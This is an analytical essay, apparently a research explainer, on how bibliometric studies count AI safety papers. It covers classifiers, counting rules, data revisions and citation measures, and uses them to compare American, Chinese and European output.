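American researchers published the most in both robustness and interpretability. In robustness, Chinese output grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020 but remained clearly below American output. In interpretability, the EU was a close second to the United States, and China was much further behind. CSET suggested that the EU's 2016 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, might be one reason for the EU's high output in interpretability, because researchers expected that the law could require companies to explain automated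 decisions.

These figures predate ChatGPT, and the groups are not a complete sample of safety research. CSET also estimated that about a fifth of the papers in one of its two interpretability groups were irrelevant to interpretability. The difference between China and the EU was probably too large for these faults to explain, but it may have changed since.

*The State of AI Safety in China*, a survey of Chinese papers, also found little interpretability research, partly because it excluded work on small models. Alignment was the most common subject, but the survey's alignment category includes "unlearning", which removes selected knowledge from a model, so it is not the same as alignment training in the conference study. The survey has no American or European counterpart.

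Policy and company documents are weaker evidence of what a country researches, because they can emphasize a problem on which its researchers publish little, or the reverse. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found that Chinese documents tended to treat poor interpretability as an inherent problem of AI, while American ones were more optimistic about using interpretability in governance.

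Europe's strength may extend beyond interpretability. ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* found at least one European country, counting the United Kingdom, among the top three producers in 13 of 18 groups of papers on trustworthy AI. But the groups include privacy research, which ETO mostly leaves out of its safety count, and a top-three ranking does not show how many papers a country published.

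If these patterns still hold, excluding interpretability would narrow the American lead over China and weaken the EU's position relative to China. Excluding alignment training might widen the American lead over China, but this is much less certain because it depends on the Chinese survey alone. The conference study doesn't break its subjects down by country, and CSET's breakdown is too old to show how large either effect would be today.

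## Finding and classifying the papers

Researchers have to apply their definition of safety research to far more papers than anyone can read. ETO trained a classifier, a program that labels each paper as safety research or not. Two CSET researchers picked whole groups of papers that cite one another, while Concordia AI compiled a list of individual papers. The 2026 conference study used a language model to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. The resulting totals range from about 130 to about 45,000 papers.

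### A classifier built from keyword rules

ETO's corpus merges records from The Lens, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Papers with Code and the preprint server arXiv. The same paper often appears in several of these sources, or as a preprint and later in a journal, so a program removes the duplicates. It treats two records as one paper if they share two of the following: title, abstract, reference list and DOI, a publication's standard identifier. One is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. The merged record keeps the earliest publication year.

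Each paper then has to pass two classifiers. The first, trained on the subject tags of arXiv papers, identifies papers about AI. The second identifies which of those are about safety. If the first classifier rejects a safety paper, that paper is not counted, even if its subject would be obvious to a human reader.

ETO built the safety classifier in five steps:

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Some came from the general AI literature and others from safety-relevant conferences, workshops and code repositories.
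2. ETO added 15,000 unmarked AI articles and divided the collection into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%).
3. Using the development set, ETO wrote 83 rules that vote on whether an article is safety research. Of these, 69 look for particular words, patterns or dates, and 14 use groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision.
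4. The rules voted on the training articles. In the development set, an article received about five votes on average, and the rules disagreed on roughly a tenth of the articles.
5. ETO trained a statistical model on the labels that came out of the votes, tested it on the validation set and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

This method, called weak supervision, extends a few thousand human judgements to a much larger training set, but it also carries over the weaknesses of the rules. Some of ETO's rules use the year of publication. If the final model learned that recent articles are more likely to be about safety, it would exaggerate the field's growth. Vocabulary could cause the opposite error. ETO's list of major changes since the Almanac's launch in May 2023 doesn't include a new safety classifier, and terms such as "scheming" have become much more common since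 then. A classifier that doesn't recognise them would miss more papers in recent years than in earlier ones.

### Whole clusters and single papers

In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco of CSET identified the 18 clusters of papers on trustworthy AI in the Map of Science. According to ETO, these clusters contained about 30,000 articles from the previous five years. Their main concepts were privacy protection, explainability, robustness, fairness and gender bias.

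The total is close to ETO's count of safety articles for 2017–2022, but this is largely a coincidence, because the clusters include privacy research and leave out safety papers in other parts of the map.

An analyst who classifies papers by cluster makes one decision for hundreds of papers. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 papers in one cluster are about trustworthy AI, and 100 of the 1,000 in another. An analyst who accepts only the first cluster counts 300 irrelevant papers and misses 100 relevant ones. If most of those 100 come from one country, the mistake also distorts the ranking of countries. Unlike keyword searches, clusters can pick up a paper that uses unusual terms, as long as it cites the same literature as the others. But clusters are likely to be slow to show a new subject, because it needs time to build up citations.

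Concordia AI has a far smaller database. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, it collected preprints and papers released between April 2023 and May 2024. It found nearly 15 a month in the last six months, about two and a half times the average of 6 a month in the seven months before. At those rates, the total would be about 130 papers. These figures predate the edition Concordia AI released in July 2026.

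A person selecting papers individually can judge things that are hard to write into a keyword rule, such as whether Chinese authors made a "substantial contribution" to an international paper. But another team might judge the same paper differently, and this matters in a small database. ChinaTalk reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, so a stricter or looser view of that laboratory's work could noticeably change the national total.

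### A language model as the reader

The 2026 conference study covered all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, to classify them, and 2,328 (4.2%) fell in the safety class.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
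| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The missing NeurIPS papers will raise the 2026 count but may not change the share much, because the three conferences have had similar shares.

Safety's share grew about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. If the model wrongly included three of them, the true growth would be about 37-fold. If it missed another nine, the growth would be about 12-fold. The rise of eight percentage points would hardly change in either case, so it is the better figure to quote.

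The study does not report the language model's precision or recall, but the 2019 figures limit how often it could have mislabelled other papers as safety papers that year. Even if all nine papers it labelled as safety were mistakes, they made up only about 0.3% of the papers it read. At that rate, such mistakes would account for at most 0.3 percentage points of the 8.3% in 2026. The error rate may have risen since 2019, because many more capability papers now concern language models and use some of the vocabulary of alignment.

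*Whose Safety?* found a similar share for 2025, 6.4% against 6.1%. This suggests that the overall level is roughly right, although the two studies may have counted different papers.

ETO also uses a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, for two newer subjects in its corpus, large language models and chip design. The model first summarises a paper in one sentence and then classifies it from the summary. ETO reports that this takes much less effort than training a classifier because it needs far fewer hand-labelled papers. ETO still labelled a random sample by hand to evaluate the results. Its documentation describes only the older method for AI safety.

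### Why 2% and 8.3% can both be right

Most of the difference between ETO's 2% and the conference study's 8.3% comes from the years they cover. ETO's figure is an average for 2017–2022 and hardly changed when ETO moved the period to 2018–2023, while the 8.3% is for 2026 alone. From 2019 to 2023, the conference study found 215 safety papers among 22,661, or just under 1%, which is about half of ETO's share for roughly the same years. A lower share is to be expected, because the conference study's definition excludes fairness and explainability.

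The two studies also calculate safety's share from very different totals. ETO's 45,000 safety articles make up about 2% of AI research, which implies roughly 375,000 AI articles a year. These include hospital studies that use an existing model to read X-rays. The three conferences accepted 12,249 papers in their largest year, about 3% of ETO's yearly total. Even if safety made up 8.3% of those papers and only 1.8% of all other AI articles, its overall share would still be about 2%.

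The sources also date papers differently, which has a smaller effect on their counts. If researchers post a preprint in October 2024 and present the paper at ICLR in 2025, ETO counts it in 2024 and the conference study counts it in 2025. Because the field is growing so quickly, this can noticeably change the figures for any single year.

Nobody has yet separated the effect of the definitions from the effect of the venues, but the data to do so are public. ETO's Emerging Technology Overlay dataset contains the classifier's labels for papers listed in OpenAlex, a free index of research. The conference study's labels are also public. A researcher could match the two sets of labels and count how many of the same conference papers each method classifies as safety research.

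### What the searches leave out

The most obvious omission is papers available only in Chinese, which lowers China's count. Many appear in Chinese journals that ETO's sources don't cover, and ETO says Chinese policies have made such data difficult to obtain. The Almanac also excludes any paper that has neither an English title nor an English abstract. ETO describes Chinese as the most common language in academic publishing after English, but the most common language for titles in its corpus after English is Japanese, at 5%, which suggests that much Chinese work is missing.

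Neither ETO nor the conference study estimates how many safety papers are written in Chinese. ETO's published shares imply about 3,600 safety articles from China and 12,000 from the United States for 2017–2022. China would match the American total only if ETO had missed about 8,400 Chinese papers, more than twice the number it found. It seems unlikely that ETO missed that many, but a smaller number could still narrow the gap considerably.

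It is harder to predict how adding the missing Chinese-language papers would change safety's share of Chinese AI research, because those papers include capability research as well. The share would stay the same if safety research is equally common in the Chinese-language and English-language papers. It would rise if researchers write about content security mainly in Chinese and the analyst counts that work as safety research.

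The Overlay's AI and safety labels are blank for works without an English title or abstract, because the classifiers never ran on them. Treating the blanks as "not safety" would understate the share of any country that publishes much in its own language, including several EU members. But ETO also records the language of each title, so a researcher could pick out the Chinese works and have a language model classify them. The resulting estimate would be a minimum, since papers from many Chinese journals would still be missing, but it would be better than none.

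The conference study leaves out journals, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, as well as preprints that never reached one of its three conferences. It acknowledges that much safety work appears in these places. Some subjects have clear gaps, with only nine of its 2,328 safety papers about AI control and five about "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result.

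All four counts omit blog posts and informal reports, which probably lowers the United States' figures most. ChinaTalk describes a Western network of small nonprofits where young researchers can spend years on an unfashionable idea, and says China has few equivalents. A nonprofit can publish on its own website, whereas a doctoral student usually needs formal papers. The omission would also lower the United Kingdom's figures, but those do not affect a figure for the EU.

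It is less clear whose research the other gaps in the conference study understate. Workshop papers and preprints come from all three places, and the study does not break them down by country. Leaving out journals may understate the EU's share if European research on trustworthy AI appears more often in medical, legal or social science journals. That is plausible, but none of the four counts tests it.

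None of these methods cover research that companies and armed forces never publish, and ETO says it cannot tell how much exists. Companies also publish some work outside the usual research venues. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or similar documents for some of their major models. Counting these would probably add more to the American total than to the Chinese one.

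ETO also warns that its data for the latest two years may have material gaps, because its sources take time to add new publications. The delay leads to a greater undercount for countries whose output is growing quickly, as China's is in ETO's latest figures, than for slow-growing ones, because a larger share of their papers is recent.

### How labelling errors shrink a gap

Even with a complete corpus, a classifier misses some safety papers and wrongly labels some other papers as safety research. Its false-positive rate is the share of non-safety papers that it wrongly labels.

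Suppose two countries each publish 10,000 AI papers. Safety papers make up 5% of the total in Country E and 1% in Country F. The classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Country E | Country F |
|---|---|---|
| True safety papers | 500 | 100 |
| Safety papers correctly labelled | 400 | 80 |
| Other papers wrongly labelled as safety | 95 | 99 |
| All papers labelled as safety | 495 | 179 |
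| Measured share | 4.95% | 1.79% |

Country E has five times as many papers as Country F, but the measured ratio is only 2.8. Country E's total is nearly correct because the 95 papers included by mistake almost offset the 100 that were missed. Country F's total is 79% too high.

Missed papers alone would not have changed the ratio, since 400 to 80 is still five to one. The false positives shrink it because they come from the non-safety papers, and the two countries have almost the same number of those. Precision is therefore 81% in Country E and 45% in Country F, even though the classifier has the same error rates in both.

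To correct the measured shares, let p be the true share, q the measured share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The measured share consists of the safety papers found plus the false positives:

q = rp + f(1 − p)

Solving for the true share gives:

p = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

For Country F, this is (0.0179 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.01, which is the correct 1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

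The correction fails if the analyst applies the same error rates to two countries whose actual rates differ. Suppose that safety papers make up 3% of all papers in both countries, but recall is 80% in one and 60% in the other because researchers there use different terms. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the measured shares are 3.37% and 2.77%. The first country appears to lead by over a fifth, and correcting both shares with the same recall figure would not remove this false lead.

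### Applying the correction to ETO

On its validation set, ETO's classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. The precision is close to the 74% minimum for the individual rules, but the two figures measure different things. ETO does not publish a false-positive rate, but its other scores imply a rate of about 13% on the validation set, where about 31% of the articles were safety research.

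The classifier must make fewer errors across the whole corpus than it did in the test. If it wrongly labelled 13% of ordinary AI papers as safety research, ETO would have found that at least 13% of AI research concerned safety, instead of 2%. The test error rate was probably higher because ETO drew many of the test articles from safety-relevant sources, which contain more borderline cases, while most AI papers are much easier to reject.

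The false-positive rate in the full corpus must therefore be about 2% or less, but differences within that range still greatly change the corrected share. The next table shows the corrected values for a measured share of exactly 2%, assuming a recall of 79.8%.

| False-positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% |

If the precision of 73.1% also held in the full corpus, the false-positive rate would be about 0.55% and the corrected share would be 1.8%, close to the published figure. But precision tends to fall when safety papers are rarer, as it does in Country F, so the true share could be lower.

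Classification errors affect the comparison between countries even more. Semafor reported ETO's shares as 5% for the United States and 1% for China. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% in both countries, the corrected shares would be about 5.7% and 0.6%, a ninefold gap rather than a fivefold one. The exact multiple is unreliable because Semafor rounded the shares, and China's 1% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. Still, if the error rates are the same in both countries, false positives make the American lead in share look smaller than it is. Lower recall for Chinese papers would make it look larger, but ETO's documentation doesn't include separate scores by country.

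The human labels are uncertain too. When other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the original label 75% of the time. If 31% of those articles were safety research, as in the validation set, two people labeling at random in those proportions would have agreed 57% of the time. ETO's scores imply that the classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85% of the validation articles. The samples differ, but disagreement over the definition may well be a larger source of error than the classifier.

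Analysts can improve the comparison by checking by hand a random sample of the papers labelled as safety research from each country. They can then estimate the true number by multiplying the country's count by the sample's precision and dividing by recall. Three hundred papers per country would be enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. Estimating recall takes much more work, because the missed papers are scattered among those the classifier rejected. If safety's true share is 2% and recall is 80%, only about four in every thousand rejected papers are safety research, so a reader would have to check about 25,000 of them to find a hundred.

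## Assigning papers to countries and calculating the gap

If three researchers at American universities and one at a Chinese university write a safety paper together, full counting adds one paper to each country's total. Fractional counting splits a single paper between the two countries.

| Counting rule | United States | China | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
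| Fractional, by country | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First author only, if that author works in the United States | 1 | 0 | 1 |

ETO uses full counting, so a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France counts once for each country. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* uses fractional counting by author, which would give the three countries 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 of that paper. *Whose fairness?*, the study of research on AI bias, counts only first authors.

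Full counting measures how many papers a country's institutions took part in. Fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the world's output they produced, assuming all authors contributed equally. Countries' shares add up to 100% under fractional counting but can add up to more under full counting.

Under full counting, a joint US–China paper counts once for each country, which moves the ratio of their totals closer to one. The latest edition of the Emerging Technology Observatory's Almanac lists 11,829 American and 6,772 Chinese safety articles, a ratio of about 1.7. If 1,000 of these were joint articles and each counted as half an article for each country, the totals would be 11,329 and 6,272, and the ratio would rise to 1.8. The difference would still be 5,057 articles.

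Under full counting, a paper with American and British authors counts as one whole paper for the United States and adds nothing to China's total. This favours whichever country's researchers work more often with foreigners. Without data on all international collaborations, it is unclear whether fractional counting would raise or lower the American lead.

Two analyses of all AI research in 2025 used the same index, OpenAlex, but got different results. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* used full counting and found Chinese institutions on roughly twice as many papers as American ones. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* used fractional counting and found a ratio of three to one. The two analyses also selected AI papers differently, so the counting rule may explain only part of the difference.

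### Authors, laboratories and territories

None of these rules uses nationality, and the Almanac has no data on how many of its American articles have an author who is a Chinese citizen. Its notes wrongly describe missing affiliations as missing "author nationality". Because the rules use affiliation, the gap can change when researchers move, even if their research stays the same. If a team that writes 20 papers a year moves from Pittsburgh to Beijing, the American lead over China shrinks by 40 papers a year.

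Some authors list two affiliations. ETO records all of an author's organisations, so a paper by one professor with posts in Pittsburgh and Beijing should count once for each country. In the four-author example, suppose one of the three American authors also has a post in Beijing. Full counting still gives one paper to each country. Fractional counting could split that author's quarter between the two countries, giving the United States 0.625 and China 0.375. But *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* warns that the actual credit depends on how OpenAlex recorded the affiliations, which it does not always do consistently.

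Multinational companies cause a similar problem. ETO takes an organisation's country from ROR, a public registry of research organisations, or from its own model if the organisation has no ROR entry. It also tries to match different names for the same employer, such as "Google" and "Google UK". Papers from a Google laboratory in London may count as American if ETO treats the laboratory simply as Google, but they count as British if it keeps the laboratory separate. Papers from an American company's laboratory in Beijing could likewise count towards either country's total.

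The possible error is fairly small. Six of the ten companies with the most safety articles are American. Together they have 1,331 articles, about 11% of the American total. Even if a quarter of those belonged to other countries, the American total would fall by less than 3%.

The treatment of Hong Kong could affect the gap more. ETO uses "country" for any place with its own code in the ISO 3166-1 standard, including Hong Kong. According to its documentation, such territories "may or may not appear" separately from the states they belong to, so China's 6,772 articles may exclude those from Hong Kong's universities. Hong Kong is not on the Almanac's list of the ten leading countries, where Japan is tenth with 931 articles. If Hong Kong has a separate total, it is therefore at most 931, and adding all of it to China's would lower the American lead from 1.7 to about 1.5. The true effect would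 be smaller, because papers with mainland co-authors already count for China.

### ETO's three editions

ETO has published three editions of its safety figures, each covering six years. In the table, the article counts for the two earlier editions, and the world total for the latest one, are estimates calculated from rounded shares.

| Years | World total | American share | Chinese share | American articles | Chinese articles | US-to-China ratio |
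|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 12,000 | 3,600 | 3.3 |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 13,500 | 5,400 | 2.5 |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 11,829 | 6,772 | 1.7 |

The American lead appears to have almost halved. China's share stayed at 12% only because its output grew about as fast as the world total. But each edition covers five of the same years as the previous one, so such a large change in two steps needs an explanation.

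### Articles with no known country

One possible cause is missing country information. ETO counts articles without a known country in the world total but cannot add them to any national total, which lowers every country's share. This may also change the ratio, depending on which countries' articles lack the information.

| | All countries known | 40% missing for both | 50% missing for the US, 20% for China |
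|---|---|---|---|
| American papers | 300 (30%) | 180 (18%) | 150 (15%) |
| Chinese papers | 150 (15%) | 90 (9%) | 120 (12%) |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

In ETO's corpus, about 21% of records have no author data, and 28% of the distinct organisations have no country. The share of safety articles without a country is unknown, but it may be large. In the latest edition, the top ten countries for safety research account for at most 57% of safety articles, while the top ten for AI research overall account for about 70% of all AI articles. The remaining articles come from smaller producers or have no known country.

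The gap in the records may also have grown. The combined American, Chinese and European share fell from 71% in ETO's 2017–2022 edition to 60% in the 2018–2023 edition. Growth elsewhere probably explains some of the drop, but India, the largest producer outside these three places, has only 4% even in the latest edition.

However, missing country data does not explain the change in the ratio well. If it had cut the American share from 40% to 30% and affected both countries equally, China's share would have fallen from 12% to 9% and the ratio would have stayed at 3.3. For missing data alone to reduce the ratio to 1.7, ETO would have had to lose the country data for almost half the American articles and none of the Chinese ones.

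### Revisions to the data

The American count fell from about 13,500 to 11,829 between the last two editions. The later edition replaces 2018 with 2024, and American output in 2024 was 66% higher than in 2019. Unless 2018 was unusually productive, this replacement should have raised the American total, so the fall must come from changes to the data.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) lists such a revision in its change log for 16 October 2025. It changed the underlying sources, the research fields and the program that identifies authors' organisations. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that the new program added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, which lowered some publication counts. The revision also dropped data from Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of publications. ETO found this loss fairly even across regions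 and fields.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of the revision from the effect of the change of years. Growth of 66% over five years is about 10.7% a year, and China's 365% is about 36% a year. If growth was steady, dividing each latest total by its one-year growth factor gives the total that the revised data would show for 2018–2023.

| | American articles | Chinese articles | Ratio |
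|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023, original data | 13,500 | 5,400 | 2.5 |
| 2018–2023, estimated from revised data | 10,700 | 5,000 | 2.1 |
| 2019–2024, revised data | 11,829 | 6,772 | 1.7 |

On this estimate, the revision explains a little under half of the fall from 2.5 to 1.7, and the change of years explains the rest. This split is approximate because growth was not steady, and ETO reported an especially big jump in 2023. The revision removed about 21% of the American articles but only 8% of the Chinese ones. The loss of Web of Science could account for most of the Chinese decrease. Corrected affiliations may explain the larger American decrease, but ETO has not broken the corrections down by country.

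The earlier drop, from 40% to 30%, is harder to explain. Moving the period from 2017–2022 to 2018–2023 added about 15,000 articles to the world total but only about 1,500 to the American one. Judging by ETO's growth figures, the world produced about 2,200 safety articles in 2017. If 40% of those were American and the figures for 2018 to 2022 did not change, the American share in 2023 would have been about 14%. It is hard to believe that the share fell so far in one year after averaging 40% over the previous six.

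ETO therefore probably revised the shared years as well. Its change log lists only the addition of new subjects in December 2024 between these two editions, but ETO continuously adds records for earlier years. It also described the American decline among top-cited articles as "a couple percentage points" relative to Europe, when its published American figure had fallen by 14 points. It may have been comparing the new figures with an updated version of the old ones.

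A new safety classifier is a less likely cause, since the change log does not mention one. But the safety count also depends on ETO's general AI classifier, and ETO has at some point replaced that classifier's underlying language model.

Further revisions are likely. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that the index, one of ETO's sources, recovered 23.9 million missing affiliation entries and restored the institutions of about 20 million works. Country totals for past years could change again even if no papers are added for those years.

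### Growth within the latest edition

Chinese safety output grew 365% from 2019 to 2024 and American output grew 66%, so the yearly US-to-China ratio fell by 64% (1.66 ÷ 4.65 ≈ 0.36). These figures come from a single edition, so a revision between editions cannot explain the fall.

If growth had been steady, American institutions would have gone from about 1,510 safety articles in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and Chinese ones from about 460 to 2,130. The ratio of American to Chinese articles would have fallen from 3.3 to about 1.2. The 2024 ratio depends on when the growth occurred. If all of it came in 2024, the ratio would have been 0.9, with China slightly ahead. If all of it came in 2020, the ratio would have been 1.6.

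Some of China's growth may come from researchers who used to publish only in Chinese and now add English abstracts, so they appear in the Almanac for the first time without having done any more safety research. But the growth rates differ so much that the gap most likely did narrow. A six-year average overstates the American lead at the end of the period.

### Why the EU needs its own count

The latest edition lists 2,588 safety articles for Germany, 1,159 for France and 1,047 for Italy. Their sum, 4,794, is the maximum for the three countries together, because a paper with authors in Berlin, Paris and Rome is counted in all three totals. If every French and Italian article also had a German author, the true number would be 2,588.

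The correct total subtracts the papers shared by each pair of countries and then adds back those shared by all three, because the subtraction removes them completely:

Total = G + F + I − GF − GI − FI + GFI

In a hypothetical example, Germany and France share 200 papers, Germany and Italy share 150, and France and Italy share 100. Each of these counts includes the same 40 papers involving all three countries. The number of distinct papers is 4,794 − 450 + 40 = 4,384, so adding the three national counts to get 4,794 would overstate it by about 9%. An EU total requires the same correction for 27 countries, which is practical only with a list of the individual papers.

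With public data, it is easy to count the same paper more than once by adding national figures. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics* gives the number of AI articles per country but does not show which articles are counted for more than one country. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) calculates regional and global totals from these figures, so a French–German paper counts twice in each of its European and world totals.

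ETO's Country Activity Tracker can combine the EU's member states into one group, but its documentation does not specify whether a paper with authors in several member states is then counted only once. For safety research, an analyst could instead match the article labels in ETO's Emerging Technology Overlay with affiliations from OpenAlex and count each paper with an EU author once. Fractional counting also avoids double counting, because the shares of a paper assigned to different countries never add up to more than one.

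ETO put the European share of safety research at 19% for 2017–2022 in one article and 18% for 2018–2023 in another. Neither article defines "European", so the figures may or may not include the United Kingdom. ETO's tracker lists the EU as a political group, separate from regions such as Africa and Oceania. This suggests that "European" refers to the continent, which would include the UK and Switzerland.

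The figures for all AI research, however, are weak evidence that ETO's "Europe" excludes the UK. ETO gave Europe 17% and the United States 18% for 2017–2022, a ratio of 0.94. In *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, the EU-to-US ratio for 2020 was 0.93 without the UK and would have been 1.16 with it. But that study used a different corpus and fractional counting, so the close match may be a coincidence.

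If ETO's 18% includes the UK, the EU's share would be lower, perhaps by around four percentage points. British papers with an EU co-author would still count towards the EU total. The EU would probably still have been ahead of China's 12% in 2018–2023. That lead may since have disappeared, because Chinese output grew much faster than German (139%), French (109%) or Italian (176%) output, but the latest edition has no European figure to confirm this.

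### Specialisation in safety

The specialisation index compares safety's share of a country's AI papers with its share of the world's:

Index = (country's safety papers ÷ country's AI papers) ÷ (world's safety papers ÷ world's AI papers)

A value of 1 means that safety's share is the same in the country as in the world. With Semafor's figures of 5% for the United States and 1% for China, and ETO's 2% for the world, the index is 2.5 for the United States and 0.5 for China.

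Semafor's shares cover 2017–2021, while the world figure also includes 2022. This difference does not seem to be a misprint. ETO attributes 18% of about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017–2022 to the United States, or about 216,000. That is about 43,000 more than Semafor reported, a plausible American output for 2022 alone.

The index also equals a country's share of the world's safety papers divided by its share of the world's AI papers. ETO published both shares for 2017–2022, and they give an index of 2.2 for the United States (40% ÷ 18%), 0.5 for China (12% ÷ 25%) and 1.1 for Europe (19% ÷ 17%).

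The Emerging Technology Observatory's latest count of all AI articles allows the same calculation for 2019–2024. Its rounded shares imply world totals of about 56,000 safety articles and 1.84 million AI articles, so safety's share is now about 3%.

| | AI articles | Safety articles | Safety's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
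| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% | 1.1 |
| France | 40,424 | 1,159 | 2.9% | 0.9 |
| Italy | 42,216 | 1,047 | 2.5% | 0.8 |

Safety's share of AI articles is about three times as large in the United States as in China, because China publishes 1.76 times as many AI articles overall and the United States publishes 1.75 times as many safety articles (1.76 × 1.75 ≈ 3.1). The American index fell from 2.2 to 1.5, but missing countries and revised data could account for more than half of that fall, so it is not good evidence that American researchers lost interest in safety. In the latest edition's data, safety's share of American AI research rose by about 23% between 2019 and 2024 (1.66 ÷ 1.35).

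China's AI output as a whole grew 119%, and safety's share of it more than doubled (4.65 ÷ 2.19 ≈ 2.1). If growth was steady, that share would have risen from about 0.9% to 1.9%, while the American share rose from 4.0% to 5.0%. The American share would thus have gone from over four times China's to about two and a half times, but the gap would have stayed at about three percentage points.

China's lead in AI research overall is fairly recent. According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, China's share of the world's AI papers was 4.90% in 2000, compared with 27.56% for the United States and 29.53% for the countries now in the EU. Provisional figures for 2025 show that the EU's share had fallen to 12.40%, close to the American share and about a third of China's. China's share fell from 28.66% in 2010 to 17.02% in 2015 before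 it more than doubled. This swing may partly reflect changes in what OpenAlex indexed.

A low index does not necessarily mean that a government or its researchers neglect safety. In the same data, India's index is 0.4 and Japan's is 0.5, both close to China's, although the three countries have very different political systems. Large amounts of applied AI research in fields such as medicine or manufacturing also lower the index.

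## Using citations and venues to judge influence

A count of papers gives the same weight to a paper whose method hundreds of teams adopt and a paper that nobody reads. Analysts use citations to tell them apart, because researchers usually cite the work they build on. But researchers may also cite a paper to criticise it or to please a reviewer, so citations measure attention better than quality.

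Older papers have had more time to collect citations. ETO reduces this advantage by taking the top 10% of articles from each year separately. If researchers worldwide published 5,000 safety articles in 2019 and 15,000 in 2024, ETO would keep 500 and 1,500 respectively, and a 2024 article with 30 citations might qualify even if a 2019 article with 60 did not. The correction is weakest for the newest articles, whose ranking depends on a few months of citations. Within each year, articles published in January also have much more time to collect citations than those published in December.

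### Top-cited shares in three editions

ETO has published top-cited shares with each edition of its safety figures. The last column gives the ratio for all safety articles, for comparison.

| Years | United States | China | Europe | US-to-China ratio, top-cited | US-to-China ratio, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 58% | 20% | 15% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 2018–2023 | 44% | 18% | 17% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
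| 2019–2024 | 30% | 16% | – | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The American share almost halved, but ETO revised its data between editions, so the fall is poor evidence that American research lost influence. China's share also fell, although its output was growing much faster than America's. The ratio between the two countries is more reliable, and in the last two editions it is nearly the same for top-cited articles as for all articles. Europe gained two percentage points between the first two editions, but ETO warned that its numbers are "fuzzy estimates" and that Europe's gain on the United States might mean nothing.

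The latest edition also makes it possible to calculate how often a country's safety articles reach the top 10%.

| Country | Top-cited articles | Share of its safety articles | Citations per article | Citations per top-cited article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,643 | 13.9% | 48.1 | 235.3 |
| China | 916 | 13.5% | 35.5 | 171.8 |
| United Kingdom | 313 | 12.7% | 37.8 | 188.8 |
| Germany | 264 | 10.2% | 32.3 | 187.2 |
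| Italy | 100 | 9.6% | 25.5 | 132.6 |

A Chinese safety article is about as likely as an American one to be top-cited, so the United States leads in top-cited articles almost entirely because it publishes more articles. German and Italian articles are top-cited at close to the average rate of 10%. France is not among the ten countries with the most top-cited articles, so at most about 8.5% of its articles are top-cited.

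Among institutions, Tsinghua University has the most top-cited safety articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. Google led this ranking in ETO's first edition, and Carnegie Mellon led it in the second. A lead of 19 articles is small given the classifier's precision of about 73%. About 25% of Tsinghua's safety articles are top-cited, compared with 20% of Carnegie Mellon's, so size alone doesn't explain its lead. But Carnegie Mellon's top-cited articles average 366 citations and Tsinghua's 163, so Carnegie Mellon's have about twice as many citations in total.

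One university's rank is also weak evidence about its country as a whole. Of the ten institutions with the most top-cited articles, seven are American, two are Chinese, one is in Singapore and none is in the EU.

### Famous papers and young papers

American top-cited articles average 235 citations and Chinese ones 172, but a few famous papers can greatly raise an average. If nine papers have 20 citations each and a tenth has 800, the average is 98, although none of them has close to 98 citations. ETO's figures imply that top-cited articles, about 14% of the American total, received 68% of all citations to American safety articles. The corresponding share of citations for China is 65%. Outside the top 10%, American articles average about 18 citations and Chinese ones about 14.

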